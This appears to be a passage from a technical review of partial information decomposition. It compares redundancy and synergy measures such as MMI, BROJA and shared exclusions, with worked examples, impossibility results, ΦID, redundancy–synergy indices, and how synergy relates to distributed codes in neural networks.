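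Liardi and colleagues note that MMI agrees with Imin, BROJA and an older measure by Harder and colleagues when there are two sources and a one-dimensional normally distributed target. This agreement and the ease of calculation made MMI popular, but the agreement does not extend to targets with several components, such as the activations of a whole layer. In the earlier example of three normal variables with pairwise correlations of −0.3, treating one variable as the target gives an MMI redundancy of 0.07 bits and a synergy of 0.15 bits. With correlations of +0.3, the redundancy is still 0.07 bits, but the synergy falls to 0.04 bits. The change in the sign of O-information between the two systems therefore comes from synergy alone.

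### Unique information as an advantage in decisions: BROJA

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts from how information is used to make decisions. An agent observes one source, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on the action and the target. X₁ has unique information relative to X₂ if, for some set of actions and rewards, an agent who sees X₁ can expect a higher reward than an agent who sees X₂. Whether such a set exists depends on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other, because neither agent sees both sources.

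This criterion determines only whether unique information is zero. To measure its size, Bertschinger and colleagues assume that the size, too, depends only on the joint distribution of X₁ and Y and that of X₂ and Y. They then consider every distribution Q of the three variables that has these same two pair distributions, and define

U₁ = min I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂), over all such Q

The resulting PID is called BROJA, after the initials of its five authors. Its redundancy is the largest co-information under any Q, and its synergy is the actual joint information minus the smallest joint information under any Q. All four atoms are non-negative, and the minimization is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Among non-negative, continuous decompositions that satisfy the assumption about pair distributions, BROJA gives the most unique information and the least redundancy and synergy.

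In the XOR system, each source is independent of the target. One permissible Q therefore makes all three variables independent, which reduces the joint information to 0, so the whole bit is synergy. In the AND gate, both inputs relate to the output in the same way, so neither has unique information. This leaves 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, the same as under Imin and MMI.

For the AND gate, the Q that achieves the minimum makes the two inputs identical, although the real inputs are independent. Liardi and colleagues report the criticisms that BROJA overestimates redundancy by adding correlation between the sources in this way, and that the decision problems behind it are too restrictive. Defenders can answer that two independent inputs may support the same inference, since a 0 at either input of an AND gate guarantees a 0 at the output. This is called *mechanistic* redundancy,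 as opposed to redundancy that comes from correlated sources. A more practical limitation is that BROJA covers only two sources, although each source may be a group of units.

### Pointwise definitions and negative atoms

Observing a source can make the true value of the target look less likely. Mutual information averages over such cases and is never negative, but definitions that compute redundancy separately for each joint outcome can produce negative atoms.

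Ince's *common change in surprisal* (CCS) is meant to measure how far the sources move an observer's expectations in the same direction. It calculates co-information for each outcome under the maximum-entropy distribution that preserves each source's relationship with the target, then averages only the terms whose sign matches the changes that the sources themselves produce.

The *shared exclusions* measure, by Makkeh and colleagues, asks what two observers both know if each of them sees one source. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are both 0. Each observer can then be sure that "X₁ is 0 or X₂ is 0" is true, and this statement is their shared knowledge. The redundancy for the outcome is

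log₂ [p(y | x₁ or x₂)/p(y)]

Matthias and colleagues work this out for XOR. When both sources are 0, the shared statement rules out only the case in which both are 1. The target has its correct value, 0, in one of the three equally likely cases that remain, so the probability of that value falls from ½ to ⅓. By symmetry, every other outcome gives the same result, and the redundancy is log₂(⅔), or −0.585 bits. Since each source alone carries zero bits about the target, each must have +0.585 bits of unique information, which leaves 0.415 bits of synergy. The negative redundancy represents misinformation, because the shared statement alone would mislead an observer.

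### Starting from union information or synergy

A PID can also begin with *union information*, the information available from at least one individual source. Synergy is then the information that all the sources together provide beyond the union information. Griffith and Koch define union information as the smallest amount of information the sources could jointly carry about the target, given each source's separate relationship to it. For two sources this is the same optimization as BROJA, but it works for any number of sources. It gives one synergy value for a whole group of units, which measures how much their joint behaviour adds to the information guaranteed by their separate relationships with the target.

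*A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) derives the same union information in a different way and defines redundancy separately, as the most information a signal can carry if adding noise to any one of the sources could produce an equally informative signal. An agent with that signal could never make better decisions than an agent with any one of the sources. Both definitions allow any number of sources, but the results do not always satisfy the PID equations.

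Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, propose another measure of union information, partly because BROJA and Kolchinsky's redundancy do not account for how the sources depend on each other. Others define synergy directly. Rosas and colleagues base a decomposition on an idea from data privacy, and Varley measures synergy by how well a system withstands the removal of its components.

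### The definitions on small systems

In the *two-bit copy*, the two sources are separate coin tosses, and the target is the pair of results. Each source carries 1 bit about the target and together they carry 2, so co-information is 0 and redundancy equals synergy. The equations do not determine whether both are zero.

When the target Y is a copy of two independent bits, X₁ and X₂, Imin and MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Each source halves the number of possibilities for every value of the target, so the minimum is 1 bit, which leaves no unique information, and the remaining bit must be synergy. Under BROJA, redundancy and synergy are both zero. The target determines X₁ and X₂, so the real distribution is the only Q that BROJA allows, and each source has I(X₁;Y|X₂) = I(X₂;Y|X₁) = 1 bit of unique information.

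The table gives the redundancy, in bits, for this system and five others. In "two detectors", the target is one of three equally common animals, X₁ is active only for cats, and X₂ is active only for dogs. The dyadic and triadic distributions are James and Crutchfield's, and in each, two of the units are the sources and the third is the target. Synergy is redundancy minus co-information throughout.

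| System | Co-information | Imin | MMI | BROJA | CCS | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.585 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Two detectors | +0.25 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Dyadic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Triadic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |

Given how James and Crutchfield built the two distributions, the natural answer is 2 bits of unique information for the dyadic one, and 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the triadic one. BROJA and CCS give these answers. Imin and MMI give the triadic answer for both, because they compare only the amounts of information the sources carry, and each source carries 1 bit in both distributions. Shared exclusions does not separate the distributions either, because in both the shared statement leaves three of the eight outcomes,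 one of which has the correct target value. James and Crutchfield's finding that PID can tell the distributions apart therefore depends on the choice of redundancy function.

The two-bit copy matters in practice because it is a simple case of information split among units, like the earlier pair of units that indicate a thing's type and its size. Griffith and Koch point out that the wires in the corresponding circuit never touch, and they call the result of one redundant and one synergistic bit "palpably strange". A positive MMI synergy is therefore weak evidence of a joint code. Shared exclusions, the definition that Ehrlich and colleagues use, has the same problem to a lesser degree, which is why a binary code counts as partly synergistic in their work.

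Harder and colleagues formalized the objection as the *identity property*, which says that if the target is the pair (X₁,X₂), the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources. The weaker *independent identity property* requires only that independent sources have zero redundancy about such a target. BROJA satisfies both properties, and CCS satisfies only the weaker one.

There is a reasonable case against even the weaker rule. Suppose the target has four possible values, A, B, C and D, and A is true. One source rules out C and D, and the other rules out B and D. An observer of either source therefore knows that the answer is not D, even though the sources are independent. Ruling out D raises the probability of A from ¼ to ⅓, which accounts for the 0.415 bits under shared exclusions. The dispute is over whether two sources share information whenever they eliminate the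 same possibility, or only when that information comes from the same component of the target.

### Nineteen measures and some twenty properties

Liardi and colleagues checked the 19 measures against about twenty properties that researchers have wanted a PID to have, and supplied a proof or a counterexample wherever the literature had none. They found that no measure has all of these properties and that there is no consensus on which matter most.

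All 19 measures treat the sources symmetrically, give a single source its ordinary mutual information, and are unaffected by relabelling the values of a variable. Exchanging a source with the target can change the result for every measure. BROJA satisfies the most properties, 16, and CCS the fewest, 5. The count means little by itself, because several properties imply others and about a quarter of all the properties capture the main differences between the measures.

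Eight of the measures work with at most two sources. For three or more, only Imin, MMI and a measure by Mages and colleagues guarantee non-negative atoms, and all three violate the independent identity property. Of the five definitions in the table above, only BROJA is additive, meaning that the redundancies of two independent subsystems add up to the redundancy of the whole. CCS is the only one that is not continuous, so a small error in the estimated probabilities can cause a jump in its value. Shared exclusions is the only one that is differentiable everywhere, which helps when training a network to increase or reduce an atom.

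### Two impossibility results

There is no consensus partly because some of the properties mathematically contradict each other. The standard counterexample is the *XOR-source-copy* system, in which X₁ and X₂ are independent random bits, X₃ is their XOR, and the target consists of all three.

Each source carries 1 bit about the target. The target has only 2 bits of entropy, because any two of its components determine the third. The sources' individual information adds up to 3 bits, more than the target's entropy, so if no atom is negative, at least two of the sources must have some redundancy. The target has four possible values, one for each combination of X₁ and X₂, so for these two sources it is the two-bit copy with its values relabelled. By the independent identity property, their redundancy is zero. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, because any two of the three sources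 are independent and determine the third. Every pair therefore has zero redundancy, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that at least one pair has some.

No PID for three or more sources can have non-negative atoms, satisfy the independent identity property, and be unaffected by relabelling. Rauh and colleagues found this contradiction, and Matthias and colleagues reduced it to these three requirements. Any two of them are compatible. With only two sources, all three are compatible, and BROJA satisfies them.

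A separate result concerns targets with several components, such as an animal's species and size. Mutual information follows a chain rule: the information about two variables together is the information about one plus the information about the other given the first. If redundancy followed the same rule, a researcher could find the redundancy about both species and size by adding the redundancy about species to the redundancy about size given species.

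Matthias and colleagues show that this fails for two independent bits, X₁ and X₂, when the target consists of X₁ and the XOR of both. If we take X₁ first, the sources have no redundancy about it, because X₂ is independent of it. Once X₁ is known, the source X₁ adds no information about the XOR, so the redundancy is again zero and the total is 0 bits. If we take the XOR first, the redundancy is zero because neither source alone carries information about it. Once the XOR is known, each source determines X₁, so both carry the same bit and the total is 1 bit.

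The argument assumes only that a source with no information about a target shares none, that two sources with complete information share all of it, and that the order of the target's components does not matter. It does not require all atoms to be non-negative. Liardi and colleagues independently proved essentially the same theorem from Williams and Beer's original axioms. The target in this proof is also a relabelled two-bit copy, so the two incompatible totals, 0 and 1, are the values BROJA and MMI give for that system.

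Experimenters therefore have to calculate redundancy about a composite target for the whole target at once, because analyzing it one feature at a time can give different results depending on the order of the features.

### Ways out of the contradictions

One reply is to accept negative atoms. In the XOR-source-copy system, if neither the pairs nor all three sources share anything, the atoms that no single source can supply must add up to −1 bit. Defenders of pointwise measures interpret negative values as misinformation. Shared exclusions supports this reading because its atoms split further into informative and misinformative parts, both non-negative. Matthias and colleagues accept negative atoms if they have such an interpretation, but point out that allowing them is not enough to satisfy the chain rule. Shared exclusions satisfies it only because it also allows non-zero redundancy between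 two sources that are each independent of the target, as in XOR.

A second option is to let relabelling matter. Chicharro argues that the redundancy about a target may depend on what the target is made of. The two-bit copy would then differ from a single variable with the values A, B, C and D, even though the probabilities are the same. Liardi and colleagues consider this worth exploring, since the intuition behind the independent identity property concerns how the target came about, which cannot be determined from probabilities alone. Matthias and colleagues regard invariance under relabelling as the requirement they would be least willing to give up. They argue that uncertainty about tomorrow's weather should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Their argument seems stronger for neural networks, because the same pictures in the same four classes can be given either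 two binary labels each or a single four-way label.

The remaining replies change the PID equations. Those equations imply an inclusion-exclusion rule, which says that union information equals the sum of the single-source informations minus the redundancy. Kolchinsky rejects the rule because it takes the analogy with sets too far. In the two-detector system, Kolchinsky's redundancy and synergy are both 0. All 0.92 bits from each detector are then unique information, and together they exceed the 1.58 bits that the target contains. Gomes and Figueiredo show for an equivalent system that, under the usual equations, the same redundancy leads to a synergy of −0.25 bits.

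Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, also attribute the problem to summing the atoms. Any of the three bits in the XOR triple can serve as the target, and the other two have 1 bit of synergy about it. Adding these up gives 3 bits of synergy in a system whose joint entropy is 2 bits. For three variables, they propose a modified sum that leaves out one synergistic atom. But they show that no such sum works for four or more variables, by constructing two systems with identical atoms and different mutual information.

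Matthias and colleagues object that the parts lose their meaning in all of these proposals. Whatever X₁ reveals about the target is either also available from X₂ or not, so if the "redundant" and "unique" information do not add up to the total that X₁ reveals, at least one of them is misnamed. This is a serious objection to using such values as shares of a total, but a less serious one to using Kolchinsky's union-based synergy as a single number.

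Researchers can also give up the independent identity property, as users of Imin and MMI do in effect. Both measures assign one bit of redundancy to the two-bit copy, even though the two source bits are independent.

### From one moment to the next: ΦID

An ordinary PID treats the target as a single variable, even if it consists of several units. *Integrated information decomposition* (ΦID), which Mediano and colleagues developed, also divides up the target. In the basic case, it describes how information in the present states of two units reappears in their next states, or in the states of units in a later layer.

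Information in the present states can be redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2, or synergistic, and the same four possibilities exist for the next states. Pairing each present possibility with each next one gives 16 atoms. For example, information that both units hold now and only unit 1 holds next belongs to the atom "redundant to unique 1". The *persistent-synergy* atom, "synergistic to synergistic", is information that only the two units together carry, both now and at the next step.

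Suppose two units hold random bits that change at random from one step to the next, except that their XOR stays the same. Neither unit's present state alone predicts anything about the next states, and the two present states together predict nothing about either unit's next state alone. Yet the present pair carries 1 bit of information about the next pair, all of it persistent synergy.

ΦID inherits the problem of choosing a redundancy function and, as Liardi and colleagues note, needs one that works on both sides at once. MMI extends easily to this case: take the smallest mutual information between any group on the present side and any group on the next side. The result can be misleading. Consider two independent units that each hold a random bit and simply keep it. The natural description is 1 bit that stays unique to unit 1 and 1 bit that stays unique to unit 2. The MMI version gives these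 16 atoms, in bits:

| Present state ↓, next state → | Redundant | Unique 1 | Unique 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The rows add up to 1, 0, 0 and 1, which are the MMI atoms of the two-bit copy. Each present unit carries 1 bit about the next pair, so MMI counts 1 bit as redundant. That bit cannot be redundant in the next states, because neither unit predicts the other, so it falls under "redundant to synergistic". The same happens in the opposite direction. The two unique bits are also counted, negative atoms compensate for the double counting, and persistent synergy must be 2 bits for the atoms to sum to the correct total. With this redundancy function, two independent units can produce a large persistent-synergy value.

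## Theory: summaries that do not depend on the decomposition chosen

The size of a single PID atom depends on the redundancy function, but some averages over the atoms do not. In the two-bit copy, Imin gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while BROJA gives 2 bits of unique information. An observer can read a redundant bit from either source, a unique bit from only one, and a synergistic bit from neither alone. Under both definitions, then, a bit can be read from one source on average. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version used "Shannon invariants") proves that every PID that obeys the usual equations gives the same value for this average and for a related one. Ordinary Shannon entropies determine both.

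### Two sources

The *average degree of redundancy*, r̄, is the average number of single sources that can supply a piece of information about the target. The *average degree of vulnerability*, v̄, is the average number of sources whose individual loss would make a piece unavailable. Both averages give larger atoms more weight.

With two sources, redundant information survives the loss of either one, unique information depends on one source, and synergistic information depends on both. This gives

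r̄ = (2R + U₁ + U₂) / (R + U₁ + U₂ + S)

v̄ = (U₁ + U₂ + 2S) / (R + U₁ + U₂ + S)

The sums can be computed without knowing any of the four atoms. The first numerator is I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y), because these terms equal R + U₁ and R + U₂. The second is I(X₁;Y|X₂) + I(X₂;Y|X₁), and the denominator is the joint information. If a new definition raises the redundancy by 0.1 bits, then by the PID equations each unique atom falls by 0.1 and the synergy rises by 0.1, so all three sums stay the same.

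For the AND gate, r̄ is 0.62/0.81 ≈ 0.77 and v̄ is 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23. With two sources, r̄ and v̄ always add up to 2, so v̄ adds no information beyond r̄.

### Three or more sources

The general formulas are

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) / I(X;Y)

The information in Xᵢ alone is the sum of the atoms available from Xᵢ, so an atom available from three single sources appears three times in the first numerator. The conditional term for Xᵢ is the sum of the atoms that become unavailable without Xᵢ, so an atom appears in the second numerator once for each source it depends on. The proof assumes only that the information in any group of sources equals the sum of the atoms available from that group. It doesn't cover proposals that drop this assumption, such as Kolchinsky's.

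For three sources, the 18 atoms have these degrees:

| Where an observer can find the information | Single sources that supply it | Sources it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| In each of the three sources alone | 3 | 0 |
| In each of two sources alone, but not in the third | 2 | 0 |
| In one source alone, and in the other two together | 1 | 0 |
| In one source alone, and nowhere else without it | 1 | 1 |
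| In any two sources together, but in none alone | 0 | 0 |
| In two of the three pairs, but in no source alone | 0 | 1 |
| In one pair only | 0 | 2 |
| Only in all three sources together | 0 | 3 |

(r̄, v̄) is (3, 0) if all three sources are copies of the target, (0, 3) if the target is the XOR of all three, and (1, 1) if only one source carries any information.

Information available from any pair of sources but from no single source scores zero on both averages, so the two are not opposites. Suppose a label and an independent random number each take the values 0, 1 and 2. One unit holds the random number, a second holds the random number plus the label, and a third holds the random number plus twice the label, all modulo 3. Each unit alone is independent of the label, but any two determine it, so the label can still be recovered after any one unit is lost. Losing two units makes it unrecoverable,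 but v̄ does not measure this because it considers only one missing source at a time.

Each term of v̄ is also a minimum for the damage from ablating one unit. Gutknecht and colleagues prove that replacing a unit's output with a constant or with unrelated random values raises the remaining uncertainty about the target by exactly I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) bits, and that no rescaling of the other units can recover the loss. This result assumes the best possible readout of the damaged layer. A trained network keeps the weights it learned for the intact layer, so ablation may do more damage than the minimum, even when the minimum is zero.

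### The Hamming code

The averages can also rise together. Gutknecht and colleagues demonstrate this with the Hamming (7,4) code, an error-correcting code that adds three check bits to a four-bit message. Each check bit is the parity of three message bits. The sources are the seven bits as received over a noisy channel, which flips each one independently with a fixed probability, and the target is one of the original message bits. Their exact formulas give these values:

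| Probability of a flip | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Without noise, an observer can read the target from its own received bit. If that bit is missing, the observer can compute the target as the parity of three others, so no single bit is indispensable.

A little noise makes the other bits useful for correcting errors. Some information is then available only from several bits together, which lowers r̄ and raises v̄. With more noise, the parities become unreliable faster than the target's own bit, since a flip in any one of three bits reverses a parity. The target's own bit then supplies a growing share of the remaining information, and the observer has less to replace it with. Both averages therefore rise between flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. As the probability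 approaches 0.5, both approach 1, the value each takes when only one source is informative.

### The redundancy–synergy index and its dual

An average of this kind does not indicate how much information there is. A layer with 0.001 bits about a label can have the same r̄ as a layer with 3 bits. Multiplying by the joint information restores the scale:

RSI = (r̄ − 1) I(X;Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y)

dual RSI = (1 − v̄) I(X;Y) = I(X;Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ)

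RSI is the older redundancy–synergy index. *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, by Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, proposed it for groups of neurons. Their definition has the opposite sign, so a positive value means synergy. *Multivariate information measures* keeps their sign, while Gutknecht and colleagues use the sign shown here.

Griffith and Koch objected that with three or more sources the index subtracts the same redundancy from the synergy several times. In the PID derivation, this happens because information that k sources each supply on their own has a weight of k − 1, the number of copies beyond the first. Information that no single source supplies has a weight of −1, regardless of how many sources are needed to obtain it.

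*Multivariate information measures* illustrates this with two three-source systems. The target is the XOR of all three sources in the first system, and the XOR of only two in the second, where the third source is irrelevant. RSI is −1 for both. The dual index is −2 for the three-way XOR and −1 for the two-way XOR because it weights information by the number of sources it depends on. But it groups together all information that survives the loss of any one source, so it cannot distinguish two copies of the same information from ten.

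The dual has the same formula as a measure that Stramaglia and colleagues had already derived from the change in O-information when a target joins a group of sources. Scagliarini, Nuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients of O-information*, treated each variable in a system as the target in turn. They simulated a central magnetic spin surrounded by six others, with couplings that could not all be satisfied at once. The value was negative for the central spin, whose addition created the conflict, and positive for the outer ones. The measure can therefore help locate the units that contribute synergy, even when a researcher has no label to use as the target.

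RSI can also be interpreted without atoms, because it equals the total correlation among the sources minus their total correlation once the target is known. It is positive when sources resemble each other only because they all reflect the target, and negative when independent sources become dependent once the target is known. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* interprets RSI as a comparison between models in which the target influences each source separately and models in which independent sources jointly determine the target. With enough data, RSI is the average log-likelihood per sample of the best model of the first kind minus that of the best model of the second.

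Chechik and colleagues used the index on recordings from anaesthetized cats that heard sounds based on birdsong. They found more redundancy among 16 cells in the auditory midbrain than among 19 in the auditory cortex. When they analyzed single spikes, the redundancy was significant only in groups of more than ten cells, so a study of pairs would have missed it. They had too little data to estimate the joint distribution directly, so they assumed the cells were independent given the sound. This assumption makes the total correlation given the target zero, so the analysis could not have found net synergy.

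### What the averages cannot show

Because r̄ and v̄ are averages, they can hide a mixture of synergy and redundancy. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a target of two independent bits. The first bit is the XOR of sources X₁ and X₂, and sources X₃ and X₄ each hold a copy of the second bit. For all four sources together, (r̄, v̄) is (1, 1), the same as if each target bit were in a single source with no copy. The pair X₁ and X₂ alone has (0, 2), and the pair X₃ and X₄ alone has (2, 0). A researcher who already suspects such groups can test them, but testing every possible group would take exponentially many calculations.

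The averages also cannot distinguish James and Crutchfield's dyadic and triadic distributions because, like co-information and O-information, they use only entropies of subsets. With two units as sources and the third as the target, the averages are (1, 1) for both distributions.

A large amount of redundancy can also hide a small joint code. Suppose 50 neurons each hold a copy of one bit of the label, and two others encode a second bit as their XOR. Then r̄ is 50/2 = 25, which suggests extreme redundancy, even though half of the label can't be read from any single neuron. Here v̄ is more informative, since only the XOR neurons contribute to its value of 2/2 = 1.

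If no atom is negative, the averages do bound the amounts of redundancy and synergy. When r̄ is below 1, at least a share 1 − r̄ of the information is unavailable from any single source, which is 60% for an r̄ of 0.4. The guarantee is weaker when r̄ is above 1. With n sources, at least a share (r̄ − 1)/(n − 1) is then available from more than one source, which is 11% for ten units with an r̄ of 2.

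These conclusions depend on the choice of PID even though the averages do not. In the XOR-source-copy system, r̄ is 1.5, which implies some redundancy if no atom is negative. But under a PID that satisfies the independent identity property, the same average can arise without any redundancy, from 3 bits that are each available from exactly one source and −1 bit that is not available from any single source. With three or more sources, researchers therefore need a PID that rules out negative atoms, such as Imin or MMI, to infer redundancy or synergy from r̄ alone.

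### How the measures scale

The main practical advantage of the averages is the number of quantities they require:

| Number of units | 3 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms in a PID | 18 | 7.8 million | a number with over 55,000 digits |
| Entropies for co-information | 7 | 63 | 1,048,575 |
| Entropies for O-information | 7 | 13 | 41 |
| Mutual informations for r̄ | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Mutual informations for r̄ and v̄ | 7 | 13 | 41 |

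*Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) attributes O-information's many applications partly to this linear growth. The averages also grow linearly, but they describe information about a chosen target, so dependence that exists only among the units does not affect them.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses RSI for this reason. The sources are pieces of text, and the target is another text. The paper estimates each mutual information from how much the sources raise the probability that a language model assigns to the target. With n sources, computing RSI takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with all the sources and one with each source alone, plus a shared baseline.

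r̄ and v̄ have few terms, but some of those terms are hard to estimate. Both denominators contain the joint information, which involves all the units. Twenty units with eight possible values each have about 10¹⁸ joint states, far more than any dataset can cover. The single-source terms of r̄ are much easier to estimate, since each involves only one unit and the target. But each term of v̄ is the information in all the units minus the information in all but one. These two large quantities may be nearly equal, and their estimation errors need not cancel. If each difference is too high by 0.01 bits, the errors for 20 units add up to 0.2 bits.

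## Theory: what synergy implies about distributed or hidden computation

A synergy value describes only a joint distribution, but researchers who find synergy in a network usually want to conclude that the units compute something together, or that they hold information that is hidden from anyone who inspects them one at a time. Small codes whose construction is known can show when these conclusions hold.

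### A rotated code

Suppose a layer stores two independent random bits, A and B, in two neurons, with A + B in one and A − B in the other, rather than one bit in each. Apart from scale and sign, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A linear probe still recovers A exactly by adding the two activations and halving the result.

The first neuron can be 0, 1 or 2. A value of 0 or 2 reveals A, but a value of 1, which occurs for half of the inputs, leaves A completely uncertain. The neuron therefore carries 0.5 bits about A. The second neuron also carries 0.5 bits, because its values of −1 and 1 reveal A, but 0 does not. Together they carry 1 bit. Both neurons relate to A in the same way, so MMI and BROJA assign no unique information to either neuron, 0.5 bits to redundancy and 0.5 bits to synergy.

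This description is odd because, for every input, exactly one of the two neurons reveals A by itself. The shared-exclusions measure assigns half a bit of unique information to each neuron and no redundancy or synergy. The average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability are both 1, as they would be if a single neuron held A.

The effect is larger when the target is the XOR of A and B. The XOR is 1 exactly when A + B = 1, or equivalently when A − B ≠ 0, so either rotated neuron alone determines it.

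| Target | Neurons hold A and B | Neurons hold A + B and A − B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit unique to one neuron | 0.5 bits redundant, 0.5 synergistic (MMI, BROJA) |
| A XOR B | 1 bit synergistic | 1 bit redundant |

Any PID without negative atoms gives the values in the second row. The shared-exclusions PID, which allows negative atoms, assigns the original pair only 0.415 bits of synergy. Under every definition, the average degree of redundancy for the XOR goes from 0 to 2, although the rotation does not change the information in the layer as a whole.

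Synergy between two coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, may come from the choice of coordinates alone. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it to compensate leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The stream therefore has no natural axes, unlike a layer that applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, where the neurons are a natural choice. Treating a whole attention head or layer as one unit avoids this problem, because a reversible change inside a unit does not affect its mutual information with anything else.

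### Addition

Let X₁, X₂ and a noise term be independent normal variables with a variance of 1, and let Y be their sum. Y has a variance of 3. Knowing one source reduces the variance to 2, and knowing both reduces it to 1, so

I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = ½ log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.29 bits

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits

MMI and BROJA both give 0.29 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The synergy arises because X₂ acts as noise for an observer who sees only X₁. Learning X₂ removes that noise and makes X₁ more informative. The synergy grows as the noise in the sum shrinks, reaching 3.3 bits at a noise variance of 0.01, where the redundancy is only 0.5 bits.

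A different PID would not entirely remove the synergy for addition. If no atom is negative, redundancy cannot exceed the information in the weaker source. MMI therefore gives the largest possible redundancy and, with two sources, the largest possible synergy. The smallest possible synergy is zero or, if co-information is negative, its absolute value. Synergy can therefore range from 0 to 0.5 bits for A in the rotated code and from 0.21 to 0.5 bits for addition.

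Almost every artificial neuron begins by adding up weighted inputs. Unless those inputs are strongly correlated, units in one layer are likely to have some synergy about a unit in the next, even if the network only adds.

### A parity code

Suppose that k neurons hold independent random bits and the label is their parity. The neurons encode the label jointly, but because they are independent, no measure of dependence among the neurons alone can detect this. Their total correlation and O-information, for example, are both zero.

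Adding the label to the group lowers O-information to 1 − k. With the label as the target, the average degree of redundancy is 0 and the average degree of vulnerability is k. But these values appear only when the group contains all k neurons, and smaller groups give no partial signal to show which groups to try next. Searches that rank units by pairwise synergy have the same limitation, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge in their practical guidelines.

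The choice of target can also create synergy that a researcher has no reason to care about. Ten independent binary neurons have 1,013 subsets of two or more, and each subset carries information about its own parity only as a whole. Finding synergy is therefore informative about the network only if the target matters for another reason, such as being the correct answer or the state of a later unit.

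### Secret sharing

In a parity code, losing one neuron destroys the information. Cryptographers have more flexible codes, called *secret-sharing schemes*, in which only certain groups of participants can reconstruct a secret. In a *perfect* scheme, every other group learns nothing at all. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, gives an example in which any two of three participants suffice. With the label L as the secret and three independent random bits R₁, R₂ and R₃, the units hold

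- unit 1: R₁ and (R₂ XOR L)
- unit 2: R₂ and (R₃ XOR L)
- unit 3: R₃ and (R₁ XOR L)

Units 1 and 2 together reveal L, because unit 2 supplies the R₂ that masks L in unit 1. The other two pairs work the same way, but each unit alone looks random.

Rauh shows that each PID atom corresponds to one secret-sharing rule about which groups can reconstruct the secret. Under any redundancy function that follows Williams and Beer's axioms, all of a perfect scheme's information is in the atom for its own rule. An atom's size can then be interpreted informally as how much a system resembles that scheme. This interpretation becomes difficult when the same units share several secrets. If a PID has to treat independent secrets separately, an atom is again negative in the XOR-source-copy system. Rauh suspects that the lattice of atoms lacks terms for higher-order redundancy.

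Whenever any k of n units suffice, with k greater than 1 and less than n, the average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability are both 0, as in the earlier three-unit example. They are therefore the same whether an observer needs two or nine of ten units. The redundancy–synergy index and its dual have opposite signs in these cases, with values of −1 and +1 respectively for a one-bit label.

Neither of the usual ways to examine single units would detect such a code, because inspecting one unit gives no information about the label and ablating one removes none. The code survives the loss of any n − k units, although Riedl and Rosas list fragility as a general property of synergy. Its units depend on one another, unlike those of the parity code. In Rauh's example, the three units have an O-information of −2 without the label, so a search for dependence among them could find the group but would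 not reveal what it encodes.

There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a perfect scheme, since the network would need a source of bits unrelated to the label. The scheme is more useful as a test of how much a search could miss.

### Joint statistics without a joint mechanism

The addition example suggests a more general distinction between a system's *mechanism*, which is how it generates its states, and its *behaviour*, which is the pattern in the resulting statistics (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022, *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*). Either can involve three or more units at once without the other doing so.

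Their example has three magnetic spins, each coupled so that it tends to point the opposite way from the other two. A spin can only point up or down, so at least one pair must agree. If the couplings are very strong, the six configurations in which exactly one pair agrees are equally likely. The total correlation is then 0.42 bits, but the mutual informations of the three pairs sum to only 0.25 bits. O-information is −0.17 bits, which indicates net synergy even though every coupling joins just two spins.

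A joint mechanism can also produce little synergy. Suppose a unit computes the XOR of X₁ and X₂, where X₁ is a fair coin but X₂ is 1 for only one input in a hundred. The unit's output then nearly always equals X₁, and the synergy under MMI is 0.08 bits instead of the 1 bit that two fair coins would give. The circuit is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dataset. This matters for language models, where most features are inactive on most inputs.

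*Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) studied systems that combine pairwise and group interactions. Synergy appeared only at the level of groups and depended non-linearly on the relative strengths of the two kinds of interaction, so the amount of synergy does not reliably indicate how strong the group mechanism is. Pérez-Reche defines the order of a mechanism relative to the chosen variables, the states the system can reach and the law that governs the system. For example, if two features never occur together, a term for their joint effect makes no difference and can be dropped.

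Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend treating PID atoms as descriptions of behaviour. A researcher can support a claim about mechanism by ablating units, or by comparing how well models with interactions of increasing order fit the data.

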